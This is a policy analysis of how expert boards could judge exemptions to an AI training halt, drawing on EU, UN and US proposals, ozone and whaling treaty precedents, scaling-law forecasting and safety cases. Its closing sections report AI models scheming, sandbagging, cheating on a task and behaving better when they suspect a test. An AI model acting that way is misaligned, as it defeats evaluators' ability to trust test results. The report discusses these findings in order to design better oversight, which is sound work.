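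Applicants to the EU panel must declare any interest that compromises their independence or could reasonably be seen to do so, including relevant circumstances of close family members. The European Commission's rules require them to update the declaration before appointment and whenever their circumstances change. The AI Act makes these declarations public and requires the AI Office to manage conflicts actively. Outsiders can therefore check the interests of EU panel members in a way that Tucker and colleagues could not check those of UN panel members.

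This panel also has more influence over individual companies. If it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert. The panel cannot issue orders itself, but the Commission may then demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model. It can appoint experts, including panel members, to help with the evaluation. If the evaluation finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it.

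Part of the EU system already resembles an exemption procedure. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties such as safety testing and incident reports. A developer can argue that its model is an exception because of its particular characteristics, and the European Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The panel's tasks include advising on the classification of such models, according to the Commission's call for applicants. An exemption board would hear similar arguments from developers that their model is over the threshold but is not the kind of model the threshold was meant for.

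The stakes are much lower, though. A developer that loses the argument has to follow more rules but can keep training. If a decision wrongly favours the developer, the Commission can reclassify the model later. Under a halt, the same mistake would allow a training run that could not easily be undone.

### Senator Warner's boards

The American proposals are bills in the 119th Congress, which ends in early January 2027. Any not enacted by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

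US Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would set up an AI Risk Board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Five officials would each appoint at least one member: the institute's director, the secretaries of commerce and the treasury, and the heads of the cybersecurity agency and the National Security Agency. The commerce secretary would also appoint people from outside government. These must include leading technical experts, some affiliated with an AI developer or provider and some not, and people who know how to build tests for AI models.

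The bill reserves places for developers' experts, while the UN resolution only permits them. The bill doesn't set the board's size or any group's share of seats, so a commerce secretary could appoint one expert from developers or ten. If a member leaves early, the chair nominates a replacement, from the same group where practicable, and the other members vote on the nomination. The balance the first secretary chooses could therefore last a long time, although members can serve at most two three-year terms.

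The bill allows conflicts but has detailed rules for dealing with them:

- Members must publicly disclose all relevant financial and employment relationships, and report even the appearance of a conflict.
- They may not discuss or vote on a matter from which they or their employer "would directly and materially benefit".
- A member who breaks the conflict-of-interest policy loses the seat.

The words "directly and materially" would be a weak point if an exemption board copied them. Suppose an engineer from one AI company sits on the board when a competitor applies to train the side-effects model. A refusal would not directly benefit the engineer's employer, but the competitor's delay might benefit it a good deal. The duty to report appearances would probably reveal the conflict, but the recusal rule might still let the engineer vote.

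Members would also need a Top Secret security clearance. Anyone who failed to get one, or whom the commerce secretary barred from classified information, would have to leave the board. Clearances make sense for a board that would hear about cyberattacks and security flaws, but the requirement also gives the secretary a way to remove an expert whose opinions he or she dislikes without mentioning those opinions. An international board could not use the same system, since no American or Chinese agency would clear the other country's nominees.

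The board would decide by majority vote how to test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and would write recommendations on matters such as cybersecurity, safety budgets and risks from a developer's own staff. It would not rule on individual models. A separate part of the bill requires developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, but they would not have to follow the agency's security guidance. A developer could still train any model and release it after the waiting period.

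Warner later proposed an AI Safety Board in another bill, which opponents blocked in September 2026. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate's commerce committee, said he would prefer "independent judges". If independence means not working for a developer, the affiliated experts on Warner's first board would not qualify.

### Licensed assessors under the FRONTIER Act

Under the 22 July text of Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the government would license private bodies called independent verification organisations, and the largest developers would have to hire one. This resembles financial auditing, in which a company chooses its auditor from firms that meet a public standard. The bill has no standing board of experts to examine each developer.

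The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the ceiling in the MIRI drafts. A developer must hire a verifier if, over three years, it and its affiliates have earned more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier assesses the developer's safety plans, management and precautions, including those for models the company uses only internally. At least every six months, it reports to the developer and the government at the same time, so that the developer cannot see the findings first and press for changes.

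To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It must also give a new under secretary of commerce for AI security its methods, its plan for updating them and its assessors' qualifications. Licensed organisations must report their sources of funding and revenue and audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. The person who leads an assessment signs a statement that the organisation has no conflicts of interest. Expert panels would advise the under secretary on granting and revoking licences.

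The under secretary must revoke an organisation's licence if a change compromises its independence, if new technology makes its methods obsolete, or if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe. The last ground doesn't apply if the organisation had identified the problem and the developer had failed to correct it adequately, which gives organisations a reason to report the problems they find. None of the other designs holds reviewers accountable for approving something dangerous.

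Verifiers would also have a strong incentive to be lenient, because developers choose them. A verifier known for severity may find few customers, and very few companies would be big enough to need one. The bill leaves the definition of adequate independence to regulations, so it is not yet settled whether a verifier could employ someone who left OpenAI last month. The bill has more specific rules for a separate audit, in which outsiders would check whether large developers follow their own safety plans. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The drafters seem to have expected problems with the verifiers' independence, since they ask Congress's auditors to report on it every year.

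The bill also leaves a value judgement to the verifiers. It defines protection as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This is essentially the comparison of p, B and L from the first section. A private company would decide whether the public should bear a risk imposed by that company's own customer.

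The verifier cannot halt anything itself, but if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary, a politician, may then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, which could stop a training run already under way. Of all the powers in these laws and bills, this comes closest to control over training. However, it leaves a run lawful until the secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas an exemption board under a halt would keep the run unlawful until somebody had shown that it was safe enough.

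### Developers' experts on the four bodies

| Body | Who chooses the reviewers | Can developers' staff take part? | Disclosure of interests | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints | Yes, up to two per company | To the UN; no duty to publish | Publishing its findings |
| EU panel | European Commission | No | Public | Sending a formal alert about a model |
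| AI Risk Board (Warner's first bill) | Five US officials | Yes, in reserved places | Public | Designing tests and recommending practices |
| Verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | Government licenses them, developers hire them | Verifiers must be independent of the industry | Funding reports and a signed statement | Referring a model for an emergency order |

The two bodies that admit developers' staff produce general assessments or standards, while the two designed to be independent of developers deal with particular companies and can trigger action against them. This makes some sense, because a Google researcher helping to describe the state of AI does less for Google than one voting on whether a competitor may train a model. An exemption board would only judge named applicants, so by this pattern it should be at least as strict about independence as the EU panel.

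Excluding developers' staff deprives a panel of some knowledge, however, and the EU's rule leaves open how much of that knowledge the panel can get by other means. An exemption board could invite developers' engineers to explain a technique or criticise a proposed test, then ask them to leave before it discussed the application. That would be less useful than having them present throughout, because engineers who hear only prepared questions cannot point out what the board forgot to ask. The board could reduce this loss by giving outside engineers the technical file and asking for written comments, but the applicant may object strongly to showing its training plans to a competitor's staff.

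Excluding current employees also leaves other ties to the industry unsettled. The EU rule calls for independence from providers, while the FRONTIER Act calls for independence from the industry as a whole, which could also rule out an organisation that depends on grants from AI investors. Neither text sets a cooling-off period for people who have recently left a developer. Many of the most knowledgeable candidates for an exemption board would be recent leavers, often with shares in their former employer.

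## How have other treaties used experts to judge exemptions?

Experts have reviewed requests for treaty exemptions for decades. The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A government that wanted to keep using one of them, the pesticide methyl bromide, needed the consent of the other member states, which took advice from a technical committee. Under the 1946 whaling convention, a government can issue its own permits to kill whales for research, and an international committee of scientists can only comment. People with ties to the applicants took part in both reviews, but the advice on methyl bromide had far more effect.

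### The test for a critical use

Methyl bromide is a gas that growers inject into soil before planting to kill worms, fungi and weeds. Fumigators also use it on mills and stored food. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by 2005, and developing countries by 2015, except for uses that qualified as critical.

The test, which the member states adopted in 1997, is in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*. (The secretariat is the treaty's administrative office.) A government must first determine that going without methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption". It must also find that users have no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment and suits the crop and the place. Even then, it may allow production or imports only if:

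- users have taken all feasible steps to reduce the amount they need and the amount that escapes;
- existing stocks cannot meet the need;
- there is an appropriate effort to develop alternatives and get them approved, which for a developed country means a research programme.

Under the decision, experts review all of this except the market disruption, which the applicant's government judges. If an exemption board worked the same way, a government would decide whether its hospitals needed the drug side-effects model, and the reviewers would check whether an existing model could be used instead.

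The research condition treats an exemption as temporary by requiring the applicant to work towards not needing it. Neither of the two MIRI drafts has an equivalent, but a similar rule could require developers to keep testing smaller models.

### From a nomination to a vote

Growers could not apply to the treaty bodies directly. Their government decided whether to nominate a use, and the nomination then went through two groups of experts. Under the timetable that the member states adopted in 2004, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I*, a year's round ran as follows:

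1. The government sent its nomination to the secretariat by 24 January. Small groups from the Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee read it and sent back questions.
2. The full committee met by mid-April. It could recommend the whole amount, a smaller amount or nothing, or report that it was unable to assess the request.
3. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), a body of about 20 experts that includes the heads of all the treaty's technical committees, reviewed the results and published them in May.
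4. Governments discussed the report in July. An applicant could meet the committee and had until August to contest a cut with new evidence.
5. The committee looked again at the disputed cases, and its final report came out in October.
6. The annual meeting of all the member states made the decision.

This process is slow, but handling the requests together let the committee compare them. If strawberry growers in one country had managed without methyl bromide, growers elsewhere had to show why they could not. The 2004 rules also required the committee to explain any differences in how it treated requests for the same use.

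The committee could classify a request as "unable to assess" when the evidence was inconclusive. The rules put the burden of proof on the applicant, so a government that failed to supply the missing information could not expect a recommendation. An exemption board could adopt this category almost unchanged.

### The committee's members

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004) lists the committee's 39 members in 2004. Sixteen were government researchers, seven were consultants, five were university scientists and four were government regulators. Two worked for fumigation companies and one for the Japan Fumigation Technology Association. The other four came from two UN agencies, a German aid agency and a Colombian company.

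Governments could nominate members, and the committee also recruited its own. The co-chairs appointed members after consulting TEAP. Members served in a personal capacity and could not take instructions from governments, industry or campaign groups.

Members were rarely paid for their time. The treaty's trust fund covered travel for those from developing countries, at about $55,000 per meeting for 11 people. Members from developed countries had to find their own funding, normally from the government, organisation or company that employed them. A fumigation company could easily afford to send someone, but an independent scientist might have had to pay personally. Three people on the committee's current list still pay all or most of their own costs, according to their declarations on the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Methyl Bromide TOC Members* page.

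The applicants were well represented on the committee. Eight of the 39 members lived in the United States, which accounted for more than half of the methyl bromide requested for 2005, and five of the eight worked for its environment or agriculture departments. Members had to stay out of the discussion if they had helped to prepare a nomination or had a financial or professional interest in the result. But the committee's guidelines ranked 13 kinds of interest from most to least serious, and merely working for the department that forwarded the application came eleventh.

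These guidelines also covered people who worked for companies selling alternatives to methyl bromide. A similar rule for an exemption board would cover an engineer whose employer benefits from a competitor's delay, whom the recusal rule in Senator Warner's first bill might miss. The guidelines let some members with an interest stay to answer technical questions, but not otherwise join the discussion or the decision. This would be useful for an exemption board too, because it could question a developer's engineer without giving the engineer a vote.

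The 2004 reforms changed the membership as well as the timetable. The member states wanted about half the committee to come from developing countries, up from 12 of its 39 members. They listed the skills it needed, including agricultural economics, weed control and the regulation of pesticides, and asked it to publish which ones it lacked. In several of these fields, they gave preference to candidates who had put more than one alternative into practice. By 2024 the committee had shrunk to 18 members. Nine were from developing countries, and none were from Canada, the only country still applying.

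The member states could not agree on a new conflict-of-interest form in 2004 and postponed the decision. In 2012 they adopted guidelines under which the expert members now make annual declarations, and the secretariat publishes them. But the declarations depend on members answering accurately. One member describes himself as president of a company that fumigates tobacco and grain, then states further down the form that he has no employment or other positions.

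### The disputed exemptions for 2005

For 2005, the first year of the ban in developed countries, governments submitted more than 140 nominations totalling 18,704 tonnes. They could not agree on the nominations at their regular meeting in November 2003 and had to call the first extraordinary meeting in the treaty's history. The United States wanted exemptions lasting several years, while the European Community wanted annual reviews and smaller amounts each time. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (ExMOP-1)* (2004) reported rumours that the United States might leave the treaty, which US officials rebutted.

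In March 2004 the governments approved 13,256 tonnes for 11 countries, for one year only. They followed the experts' recommendations except in Spain's case, where they approved an extra amount after the committee said it could make no further recommendation. Later decisions brought the total to 16,050 tonnes, or 86% of what governments had requested. The United States received 9,553 of the 10,754 tonnes it wanted.

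The committee had trouble checking applicants' claims. Its co-chair, Jonathan Banks, told the meeting that when members could not verify a claim from their own expertise, they gave the government "the benefit of the doubt". Many delegates disliked this practice, which in effect reversed the burden of proof and favoured whichever government had the most information that nobody else could check.

Stocks were the worst example. The committee had no figures on them in the first round, even though an exemption was supposed to depend on there being too little methyl bromide in storage. US companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the whole US exemption for 2005, according to figures the US government published in 2006, which appear in TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). Some of this may not have been available to the growers,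 because private owners can hold stocks for other countries or for uses outside the ban. Still, the committee could not take the stocks into account without figures. A developer could put an exemption board in the same position by applying to train a new model without mentioning an unreleased one that could already do the job.

The governments also did not agree on what "economically feasible" meant. At a meeting in 2003 they discussed a cost threshold of $24 per kilogram, weighted for damage to the ozone layer, but did not adopt it. In March 2004 they decided that each applicant would describe its own method for judging economic feasibility and that the experts would use that method to assess the claim. The sociologist Brian Gareau, in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013), argues that disputes over methyl bromide shifted the treaty's focus from protecting the ozone layer to protecting growers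 from economic harm. Letting applicants choose the method probably contributed to that shift.

The California Strawberry Commission, a growers' industry body, also lobbied the meeting, asking governments to adjust its exemption. The committee appeared to support some flexibility, but after the European Community objected, it said that people had misunderstood it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin warned that if governments simply adopted the experts' figures, they might move their policy disputes into the committee. Almost at once, governments set up a group of 24 states to review the committee's procedures and membership. Seven of the group's 12 developed countries had just received exemptions.

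### Twenty years of smaller requests

The amounts requested by developed countries then fell quickly, from 4,044 tonnes for 2010 to 484 tonnes for 2014. Canada made the only request for 2025, for 2.85 tonnes to fumigate a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. The committee provisionally recommended the full amount. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* records that the member states granted it and that Canada promised not to apply for 2026.

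Most of this decline came from developed countries requesting less each time, not directly from cuts by the experts. For each year from 2005 to 2009, these countries received between 84% and 86% of what they had requested. The annual review probably contributed to the lower requests, since the committee started from the last approved amount and governments had agreed to avoid increases. Some growers may also have used old stocks, so TEAP warns against treating every reduction as a switch to an alternative.

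People who knew the industry helped make the switch from methyl bromide possible. Ian Porter, one of the committee's current co-chairs, has led research on replacing the chemical, and other members have worked on projects to eliminate it in developing countries. They could tell a government which treatments worked on which soils. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the policy scholar Edward Parson credited much of the treaty's success to expert panels on which engineers from the affected industries worked out together how to replace the banned chemicals.

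The experts' advice usually prevailed, but not always. Besides the extra amount for Spain, a clear exception came in 2022, when the committee recommended less than Australia, Canada and South Africa had each requested. Australia and Canada objected, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *34th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2022), and the governments renegotiated the amounts. Australia kept the 28.98 tonnes it had received in earlier years, because approval of an alternative had been delayed. Canada got 4.65 of the 5.017 tonnes it wanted. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXIV/9* acknowledges that Canada had "asked to diverge" from the experts' advice, partly because of the cost to a single producer, and urges governments to respect the experts' work.

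Both departures favoured the applicants. There may have been others, since TEAP's historical tables list what governments requested and received but not what the committee recommended.

The treaty also has a much larger exemption that no committee reviews case by case. Countries may use methyl bromide without a nomination to treat goods for quarantine or before shipment, and the committee has estimated this use at around 10,000 tonnes a year. It stayed large while the reviewed exemptions shrank almost to nothing. The MIRI drafts risk creating a similar exemption, because they would allow a presumption of approval for whole classes of mid-sized training runs.

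### Whaling under special permit

The International Whaling Commission, the body of member states that runs the whaling convention, voted in 1982 to halt commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. The halt did not affect Article VIII of the convention, which allows a government to authorise its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government decides how many whales they may kill and under what conditions, and it may let the researchers sell the meat.

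A government has to send the proposed permit to the commission early enough for its Scientific Committee to review and comment on it, but the government does not have to wait for approval or follow the advice. Japan used the article most. It began a research programme in the Antarctic in 1987, soon after the halt took effect, and by 2005 it had killed more than 6,700 minke whales there.

Member governments nominate many of the Scientific Committee's members, and for years the scientists who ran Japan's programme helped review it. The committee tried to work by consensus, but the proposers would not agree that their own research was unnecessary. Its reports therefore tended to present members' differing views, and any government could find support for its position in them.

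The arrangement broke down in 2005, when Japan proposed a second programme that would roughly double the catch of minke whales and add fin and humpback whales. The committee had not finished reviewing the first programme's results, and 63 of its members declined to review the new plan, but Japan went ahead with it that year.

### A panel without the proposers

In 2008 the Scientific Committee agreed to have a small panel of invited specialists examine each proposal first. A few scientists from the programme could attend to present the proposal and answer questions, but they would not write the conclusions. The panel's report then went to the full committee, where the proposers could still argue their case.

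In 2015, an expert panel reviewed Japan's plan to kill 333 Antarctic minke whales a year for 12 years. The panel concluded that Japan had not shown it needed to kill whales to meet the plan's objectives, and recommended further analysis before any were killed. Japan supplied some of that analysis, and the full committee, with the proposers present, divided over whether it was enough. Japan's fleet sailed in December and killed 333 whales.

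Keeping the proposers off the panel therefore produced a much clearer answer, but did not give that answer any more influence over the decision. The methyl bromide committee included employees of applicant governments and sometimes gave applicants too much credit. Its recommendations still usually became the decision, because no applicant could get an exemption without the other member states' agreement. For AI exemptions, requiring consent from someone other than the applicant would probably do more good than making the panel perfectly independent, though a system could do both.

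### The 2014 judgment

Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, over the whaling programme that began in 2005. The court ruled in *Whaling in the Antarctic* in March 2014, deciding by 12 votes to 4 that the permits did not fall within Article VIII. It ordered Japan to revoke them and to grant no more under that programme.

Japan had argued that the government issuing a permit to kill whales decides whether the killing is for research. The court accepted that the government has some discretion, but held that the answer cannot depend simply on that government's opinion. It asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, without trying to decide whether the science was good.

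The court accepted that the work could broadly count as scientific research, but found that the killing did not fit the programme's aims. Japan had not seriously examined whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the catch. It had not adequately justified its target of about 850 minke whales a year, and it did not revise the plan when catches fell far short. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers based on it.

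An exemption board could likewise ask whether the size of a training run fits its stated purpose. A developer with a different purpose would find it harder to justify the size than to claim an exempt purpose. The stated purpose alone is a weak safeguard, because "medical technology" in MIRI's November draft could be stretched much as "scientific research" was.

The judges also found, by 13 votes to 3, that Japan had met its duty to submit the programme for review. So a government could do everything the review procedure required and still issue unlawful permits. It took a lawsuit to correct this, and the judgment came nine years after the programme began. A board that reviews AI training could not rely on such a slow remedy.

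The judgment had a limited effect on Japan's policy. Japan's whalers killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season, but the order did not directly forbid the 2015 plan, because that was a new programme. Japan also changed its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about living marine resources. In 2019 it left the whaling convention, as it was free to do, stopped hunting in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

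### How AI training differs

If a government wanted 100 tonnes of methyl bromide, the committee could recommend 85, which would do roughly 15% less damage. FLOP are just as easy to count, but cutting a training run by 15% does not make the model 15% less dangerous. The smaller run might still produce the ability that worried the reviewers, or neither run might produce it. An exemption board would therefore be less able to make the kind of compromises that preserved the ozone treaty, such as the amount Canada received for 2023.

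Mistakes under these treaties also did less harm than a mistaken AI exemption could. Earth Negotiations Bulletin suggested that the exemptions for 2005 might not have much effect on the ozone layer by themselves, and governments could grant less the next year. There are about half a million minke whales in the Antarctic, so a few hundred unnecessary deaths, however objectionable, did not threaten the population. Giving an applicant the benefit of the doubt is tolerable when the harm builds up slowly and stops when the permit ends, but people could keep copying a dangerous model long after its permit had expired.

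The methyl bromide reviewers also saw requests for the same few crops year after year, so they could learn from bad recommendations. If a treatment worked in one country's strawberry fields, they could reasonably guess that it would work in another's. By contrast, applications to train AI might be few and dissimilar, and training methods could change between rounds.

But the biggest difference is that everyone already knew that methyl bromide damages the ozone layer and that harpoons kill whales, so reviewers mostly had to decide whether the applicant needed an exemption. Their record is good evidence that people from an industry can help to find alternatives, but much weaker evidence that they could recognise a dangerous training run before it starts.

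## Which disciplines are needed to judge a training run?

The methyl bromide committee could fill most of its seats with people who knew crops, pests and fumigation. Judging a training run requires a wider mix of expertise. A pharmacologist could judge whether existing tools predict drug side effects well enough, but probably couldn't tell whether the training code matches the plan. An engineer who could check the code may not know which molecules are poisonous.

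The developer of the side-effects model claimed only that existing models cannot do the job and that the new one will not develop dangerous general abilities. A board would want the developer to commit to several more claims before approving the run.

| What the developer would have to claim | Who can test it | What they would look at |
|---|---|---|
| The run will use 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Compute accountants | Whether the model size, data and chip time agree |
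| The model will reach a stated level of ability | Specialists in scaling laws | Forecasts from smaller runs |
| The code does what the plan describes | Training engineers | The code, the data and any later training stages |
| The model will not have dangerous general abilities | Capability evaluators | Results from similar models, and the tests planned for each checkpoint |
| The model will behave as well in use as in tests | Alignment and interpretability researchers | Behaviour with and without signs of a test, and the model's internal workings |
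| Nobody will steal the model | Information security specialists | Access to the chips, the network and the saved parameters |
| The model will not help people make poisons or break into computers | Biologists, chemists and cyber specialists | Hazardous data, and what a malicious user could get from the model |
| The remaining risk is as small as the developer estimates | Risk analysts | Missing hazards, and the assumptions behind each probability |
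| Staff would stop the run if something went wrong | Specialists in organisational safety | Who can order a stop, and what it would cost them |
| Existing models cannot do the job | Pharmacologists | Comparisons on real drugs, including with adapted models |
| The benefit would be large | Health economists | How many patients it would help, and cheaper ways to help them |

Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it.

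The first claim is the easiest to check. Training computation is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the small pieces into which developers cut text or other data. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations (FLOP), close to the usual estimate. Reviewers can also compare the claim with the number of chips the developer has reserved. By Scher and colleagues' figures for Nvidia's H100, a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would occupy about 1,150 of these chips for a month. A developer that has reserved 3,000 for two months could carry out a run five times as large and should explain why it needs so many.

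Reviewers who know the field's databases can use the same arithmetic to find a bigger problem, which an engineer without that knowledge would miss. With 100 billion parameters, the side-effects model would need 5 trillion tokens. PubChem, a large public database of chemicals, lists about 120 million compounds, which at 50 tokens each would supply only 6 billion. The developer would have to repeat those data more than 800 times or find nearly all its data elsewhere. If the rest is ordinary text, the result may be a general assistant that can also answer some pharmacology questions.

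Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, using about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. Although it is a narrow biological model, it would need an exemption under both MIRI drafts. Its developers were worried about misuse, so they left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data. A board would need a biologist to judge whether this exclusion was enough.

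### What a plan can and cannot predict

Reviewers of a planned training run must forecast what it will produce, because there is no model yet to test. Once a model is finished, testers can give it thousands of tasks, retrain it to bring out hidden abilities and examine its internal workings.

Scaling laws are the main forecasting tool. They are formulas, fitted to small training runs, that relate a model's size and data to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. The usual form is

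L = E + A/p^a + B/d^b,

where p is the number of parameters and d the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and researchers estimate it and the other constants from small models. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 for ordinary text, going from 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP lowers the loss from about 1.91 to 1.88. That is quite a precise forecast, but it doesn't tell anyone whether the larger model can design a toxin.

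Even forecasting loss requires care. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. They had to try 256 combinations of training settings at each size to get an accurate law. With 16 they could not estimate one reliably, and with four they found none. They also warn that small errors compound during extrapolation. The side-effects model would be almost 400 times the size of their largest, so a reviewer should ask how many combinations of settings the developer tried and how far the developer is extrapolating.

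Specific abilities are harder to forecast than loss. A study by Lourie's group found that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that some abilities level off as models grow and others get worse. They trained a neural network to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks, and its average error was about two percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula.

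*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It found that scores on several popular benchmarks can be predicted from the amount of computation in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Both results can be true, because popular benchmarks test common skills, and a developer that keeps its method fixed can fit a curve to the scores. A board would worry most about rare abilities for which there may be no good test, and predictions with a small average error could still be far off for those.

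Later training adds more uncertainty. According to research reviewed in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), models with similar FLOP can have very different abilities afterwards. One common method, reinforcement learning, rewards a model for good attempts at practice tasks. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the scaling of reinforcement learning as poorly understood, partly because the model learns from its own attempts, which change as it improves.

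Forecasts improve once a run is under way. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used the first 8,000 GPU-hours of a run to forecast the next 8,000 (a GPU is the kind of chip used for training). *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a similar forecast on two runs, each continued to nearly twice the computation of the part used to fit the trend. The run on mathematics stayed close to a simple upward trend, but the run on mathematics and code levelled off below what the trend predicted.

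A board could approve a run in stages. It could allow a tenth of the computation, compare the checkpoint's performance with the developer's forecast, and let the run continue only if the two match. A model that does much better than forecast should worry reviewers as much as one that does worse, because either way the developer has misunderstood what it is training. Staged approval needs people who can interpret a checkpoint within days, since the chips may sit idle while the reviewers decide.

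### How to build a safety case

A developer could put its evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They work at the University of York, and two of them specialise in safety engineering. In the approach they describe, a developer would:

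1. describe the system and the setting in which people will use it;
2. list the hazards and estimate how likely and how severe each harm is;
3. remove the hazards it can and reduce the others;
4. record the risk that remains, and who accepts it;
5. arrange all this as an argument, from a main claim down to the evidence.

For the side-effects model, one main claim might be that the model will not help anyone make a chemical weapon. The developer could support this with three smaller claims, each of which would need evidence: that it has removed information about nerve agents from the training data, that every checkpoint will do badly on tests of toxin design, and that only named staff can access the parameters.

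Feakins and his colleagues complain that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the engineering behind it. In most AI safety cases, developers argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no serious problem. Aircraft engineers also test their planes, but they rely on years of design decisions that made a crash unlikely. An exemption board would have to ask for a safety case based on design decisions, because there is no finished model to test when a developer applies.

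They also ask who decides which harms count. An influential 2024 proposal by Joshua Clymer and colleagues defines a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. If the side-effects model misled doctors and 50 patients died, a safety case using that definition would not cover those deaths.

### How to attack one

A reviewer can start by looking for a counterexample to the claim that removing nerve agents from the training data makes the side-effects model safe. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported changing a drug-discovery model to select for toxicity instead of against it. In under six hours it produced 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX, although its training data had contained no nerve agents. Designing a molecule is much easier than making it, but the experiment still undermines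 the claim, and a reviewer with no background in chemistry might never have heard of it.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of a real safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind said a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked them.

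The six reviewers assumed the system was unsafe and tried to prove it. Each read the case alone before the group discussed it, so that nobody's first impression would steer the others. They worked out for themselves how the system could cause harm, looked for gaps in the argument, and wrote three counter-arguments.

Severe harm does not always require stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing bad code that sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. An AI that can change important software might do similar damage through one bad change that nobody stops.

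The reviewers also judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in practice. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. It had not defined "severe harm" either, so the reviewers had to choose their own definition.

One round of this review took about four person-months, with little involvement from DeepMind. To do as much within the 30 days that the book treaty allows, a board would need four people working full time on one application. The reviewers knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, but some had never worked on a safety case before, which is encouraging for a board that has to train its members. An application about drugs would also need reviewers who know that subject.

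The document itself may also mislead the board. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that AI can now write a coherent safety case that no human has properly understood. They want the people who decide on training or deployment to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict what would follow from it, challenge and revise it, and to list what they do not understand. Nobody has yet tried these tests on real decision-makers, but a board could easily begin by asking each member, before voting, which assumption would do the most damage if false.

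### When a model suspects a test

Much of the evidence in an application would come from tests of earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a warning about such evidence on 2 December 2026. In 96% of runs of a test AISI conducted before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

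A model may consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is or changing its behaviour. But if it behaves better when it suspects a test, a good result is weaker evidence that the model is safe. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and every harmless model passes their test. If one in ten dangerous models would also pass, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 1%. If eight in ten would pass because they recognise the test, a pass lowers it only to about 8%.

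There is some evidence that models behave differently when they see signs of a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it tended to cheat. Adding a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative, but a board should demand this kind of comparison, with the same task given with and without signs of a test.

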